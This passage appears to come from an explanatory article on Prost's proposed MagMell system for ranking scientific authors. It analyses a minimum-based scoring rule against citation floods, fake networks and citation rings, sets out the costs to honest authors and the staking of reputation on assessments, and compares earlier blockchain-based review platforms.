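
Under the minimum rule, a cheat's score after costs is

min over *j* of [s(*j*) + sum over *i* of g(*i*) × C(*i*,*j*)] − sum over *i* of g(*i*) × c(*i*).

The theorem depends on whether there are safe weights w(*j*) for the signals. These must not be negative, must add up to 1, and must satisfy

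sum over *j* of w(*j*) × C(*i*,*j*) ≤ c(*i*) for every action *i*.

With safe weights, no action raises the weighted average by more than it costs. Prost's Theorem 1 has two parts:

- If there are no safe weights, some mix of actions raises every signal by more than it costs, and the gain from cheating has no limit.
- If there are safe weights, the gain from cheating is at most max s(*j*) − min s(*j*), the gap between the author's strongest and weakest signals. The gain is zero exactly when some safe weights put all the weight on the weakest signal (or signals, if several tie).

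Suppose there are just two signals, recognition and the trustworthiness of the people who cite the author. An honest author would have 0.4 for recognition and 0.6 for trustworthiness. One unit of fake citations costs 0.1, adds 1 to recognition and takes 0.5 from trustworthiness. The best attack makes the two signals equal:

0.4 + *g* = 0.6 − 0.5*g*, so *g* = 0.133.

Both signals are then 0.533. Subtracting the cost of 0.013 leaves 0.52, a gain of 0.12 over the honest score of 0.4. The theorem limits the gain to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. More fake citations would lower the score, because trustworthiness would then be the weaker signal.

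Under a plain average, each unit of cheating adds (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 to the score. After deducting 0.1 per unit for the attack, the author gains 0.15 per unit and keeps gaining by cheating more. If the honest signals are instead 0.6 for recognition and 0.4 for trustworthiness, cheating still helps the author under the average but not under the minimum rule, because it lowers trustworthiness, which is already the weaker signal.

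Prost acknowledges that real signals have limits, so the gain can't grow forever. If neither signal in the original example could exceed 1, the best attack on the average would use 0.6 units and gain 0.09, less than the 0.12 under the minimum rule. The theorem therefore doesn't show which rule would work better in practice.

A designer who knew the effects of this attack could also make it unprofitable with a weighted average, such as 0.3 for recognition and 0.7 for trustworthiness. But attackers keep inventing new methods, and weights that stop one may make another profitable. The minimum rule limits an attacker's gain whenever some set of weights would make the attack unprofitable, even if nobody knows what those weights are.

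The scoring rule does not help against an action that raises every signal at low cost. Suppose a better class of fake account adds 1 to recognition and 0.2 to trustworthiness, still at a cost of 0.1 per unit. Once recognition has caught up with trustworthiness, each extra unit gains the attacker 0.1 after costs. If the cost rose to 0.2, the total gain would stop growing at 0.2. The scoring rule therefore works only if entry rules and stakes make cheating expensive enough. Prost does not claim that MagMell's entry rules and stakes would do so, since nobody has measured what real attacks cost or how they affect the signals.

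### Floods, fake networks and rings in simulation

Prost compared the minimum with other scoring rules using invented authors and three kinds of attack. In a flood, the attacker publishes machine-written papers that each get 0.1 recognitions on average. In a fake network, accounts with little trust pose as outsiders and cite the attacker. In a ring, ordinary members of the attacker's own community cite the attacker, who cites them back.

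The table gives the change in rank, in percentage points, for a newcomer with one strong paper. The geometric mean multiplies the signals together and takes a root, so a very low signal lowers the result more than it would in a plain average.

| Attack | Minimum | Average | Geometric mean | Recognition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 generated papers | +3.1 | −10.4 | −21.9 | +3.0 |
| 50 generated papers | −61.4 | −2.3 | −33.1 | +18.2 |
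| 100 recognitions from a fake network | −61.8 | +34.3 | −19.0 | +33.3 |
| 100 recognitions from a ring | −61.7 | −11.8 | −42.7 | +37.5 |

Under the minimum rule, the three larger attacks also lowered the ranks of an established author and a researcher in a narrow field by 38 to 59 points. Five generated papers still raised each author's rank by 0.8 to 3.1 points, because the system has to allow honest authors a few uncited papers. These figures leave out the cost of the attacks, so even the small gains might not be worthwhile.

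Every attack produced a gain under recognition alone, the closest of the four to a citation count. The plain average failed mainly against fake networks. The geometric mean prevented gains from any attack and ranked honest authors better than the minimum did, and Prost regards it as a serious alternative.

The result for floods depends on the assumption that generated papers rarely get cited, which Prost calls the key unknown. If they were cited as often as human-written papers, the measure that catches floods would not detect them. Some of the generated papers might then be good, and lowering their author's rank would be a mistake.

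Attackers could also turn the penalty for fake citations against a rival by citing them from a few untrusted accounts, since authors can't choose who cites them. In the simulation, the newcomer lost 60 points after only 20 such recognitions. MagMell would send authors to human examiners when a screen takes away ten points or more, and the examiners could lift the penalty if they recognised the trick.

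A screen for the lowest 2% can't catch a group of colluders that makes up 5% of all authors. In another simulation, such a group ranked 34 points above honest authors of the same quality. Prost then added a fixed limit, which penalises anyone who returns more than half of the recognition they receive, and the group fell to 27 points below the honest authors. Real colluders might get round the limit by citing one another in a circle, much as reviewers could evade AAAI's ban on pairs.

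The simulated attackers could not adapt in this way because they followed fixed strategies. Prost plans a test in which strategies evolve over at least 100 generations, with the pass marks set in advance. One pass mark is that the best attack on the minimum rule gains less than five rank points.

### What honest authors lose

The minimum rule ranks honest authors less accurately than the geometric mean or the plain average. Prost gave each simulated author a true quality and measured how well their rank matched it, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The minimum rule scored 0.51, the geometric mean 0.57 and the plain average 0.62. When citations depended less on quality, the gap widened, and the minimum scored 0.31 to the average's 0.49.

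About 7% of honest authors lost rank because of a screen, and 5.1% lost enough to go to human examiners. Prost assumes that examiners would clear 90% of those authors, which leaves 0.5% of honest authors wrongly punished. In a network of 100,000 honest authors, about 5,100 people would need examining and 510 would be punished by mistake.

Authors with unusual but legitimate habits, such as fast readers or people who publish in bursts, were sent to examiners 2.7 times as often as other authors.

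Choosing a starting rank for newcomers involves the tradeoff Friedman and Resnick described. A new account would start at about the 27th percentile, so 23% of honest authors would rank higher if they dropped their account and opened a new one. Starting newcomers lower would tempt fewer people to do this but would make things harder for honest beginners. Starting them in the middle would tempt about half of all authors.

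In a simulation covering two years, excellent newcomers reached the middle of the ranking in about 10 weeks if readers spent a tenth of their reading on little-read papers. Good researchers whose work others recognised only after a year needed about 70 weeks. Prost points out that a ranking based on recognition can't reflect good work until others recognise it.

### Staking reputation on a paper

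Readers could earn reputation in MagMell by judging papers well. A reader would praise or criticise a paper and stake up to a tenth of their available reputation on the judgement. They couldn't assess their own work or work by their co-authors, anyone they had vouched for, or anyone who had vouched for them.

The system would also reject an assessment submitted too soon after the reader first opened the paper. The suggested limit is twice the average reading speed, so a reader would have to wait at least 15 minutes before assessing a 7,000-word paper. A bot could wait that long, but the limit would stop one account from assessing hundreds of papers a day.

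The system would keep the stake for up to one or two years, so that other people had time to cite the paper. It would then compare the paper's reception with a forecast made at the time of the assessment. Both would be on a scale from −1 to 1. The agreement between the assessment and the result is

*a* = *p* × (*O* − *F*),

where *p* is 1 for praise and −1 for criticism, *O* is the actual reception and *F* is the forecast. Leaving out a small bonus for informative answers, a stake σ would return

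σ × (1 + 0.3*a*) if the assessor was right, and
σ × (1 + 0.3*a*) for mistaken praise or σ × (1 + 0.45*a*) for mistaken criticism.

Suppose the forecast is 0.2 and the reception turns out to be 0.7. A reader who staked 10 points on praise would get back 11.5, while one who staked 10 on criticism would get back 7.75. If the reception were −0.3 instead, the critic would get back 11.5 and the reader who praised the paper would get 8.5. Praising a paper that everyone expects to succeed would earn very little, because the forecast would already be high.

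The system would destroy the points that a mistaken assessor loses and create new points for those who were right. Two colluding accounts therefore could not pass reputation between them by having one lose a bet on purpose, and nobody would profit from luring others into mistakes.

### Why criticism was rarely settled

In the default simulation, MagMell returned the stakes on 98% of honest criticisms and 51% of honest praise, without gain or loss, because it couldn't determine whether the assessor was right. It needed at least ten readers from outside the assessor's community to settle a judgement. Praised papers averaged 79 such readers, while criticised papers averaged 1.4.

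To test whether criticism drives away the readers needed to confirm it, Prost removed the effect of criticism on a paper's visibility, and 97% of criticisms still went unsettled. The papers that honest readers criticised already ranked low, so few people outside their own community would have read them anyway.

Prost then set aside 15% of everyone's reading for criticised papers. This cut the unsettled share only to 81%, and it drew so much attention from other work that the chance of readers noticing an average newcomer's paper fell from 51% to 30%. Prost also tried counting readers from the assessor's own community if they had no direct link to the assessor, but this left 84% unsettled and let assessors gain by praising papers at random. Prost now suggests drawing a panel of qualified readers at random whenever somebody stakes enough on a criticism, but has not tested this.

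Praise worked slightly better. Honest readers who praised papers gained 1.3% of their stake on average, while people who praised at random lost 1.3%. In a separate calculation, Prost assumes that locking up a stake costs its owner 5%. The two calculations rest on different assumptions, but if the 5% is about right, a 1.3% gain would persuade few people to take part.

Critics would also have to sign their assessments, because Prost has not yet found a way to hold pseudonymous critics accountable. A junior researcher would therefore risk angering a senior colleague for a reward that critics would almost never receive.

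Stakes on vouches for flagged papers would run into the same difficulty, so a server would have to reread a sample of those papers.

### Earlier decentralised systems and their users

Researchers have proposed dozens of decentralised publishing and reviewing systems, many of them built on a blockchain, a shared record that is kept by many computers and is hard to alter. Llop, Sánchez-Ruiz and Hassan helped design one, later called Decentralized Science, that would track reviewers' reputations and make all papers free to read. In *PubChain* (2019), Wang, Liew and Zhang implemented a platform on which authors, readers and reviewers earn credits. *PRINCIPIA* (2020) describes a free market for reviews and publications with its own reputation system, and *Ants-Review* (2021) proposes paying for open reviews on the Ethereum blockchain.

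Unlike Prost's, these designs mostly try to solve the problem that reviewers get too little reward. *Decentralized Peer Review in Open Science* (Finke and Hensel, 2024) proposes paying reviewers, publishing their anonymised reports and tracking their reputations. Paying for reviews may attract more, but it also gives people a reason to produce bad ones, so the reputation system has to resist manipulation.

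Getting researchers to use such systems has been difficult. Bitviews, a plan to publish papers on a blockchain, failed to raise the £250,000 it sought from research institutions in 2020. PEvO, a publishing project designed around the blogging blockchain Steem, had gone dormant by 2018 after attracting little interest from scientists. PEvO's *Publish and Evaluate Openly* has since announced an open test version.

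ResearchHub, which pays reviewers in its own digital currency, has attracted more users. By December 2025, it reported 8,500 completed reviews and $1 million in reviewer earnings, or about $118 per review. Its community is still small, since NeurIPS alone received more than twice as many submissions that year. ResearchHub also relies on central control. According to its *Peer Review Guidelines*, editors check every review by hand and pay $150 each for up to two of the best reviews of a paper.

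Steemit, a social network that runs on the Steem blockchain, shows what can go wrong when money buys influence. Prost notes that votes there count for more when the voter holds more of the currency, and that bots do much of the downvoting. In 2020, after one investor gained a majority of the voting currency, part of the community left and started Hive, a copy of the blockchain.

MagMell would keep money and reputation separate so that nobody could buy reputation points directly, but someone could still buy a whole account from its owner. Prost expects a purchased account to do well on several measures and to look suspicious only if its behaviour changes, but the simulations did not test this.

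MagMell would also depend on a committee of institutions, such as libraries and universities, to maintain its central record. A committee of ten could tolerate three dishonest members, but four acting together could keep somebody's papers out or stop the record altogether. The record would include what each person had read, and Prost has yet to design a way to keep this private.

MagMell would work worst when it was new, because it would compare authors with at least 50 others and need ten independent readers to settle an assessment. With a few hundred users spread over many fields, most assessments would go unsettled, so early members would have little to gain from making them.
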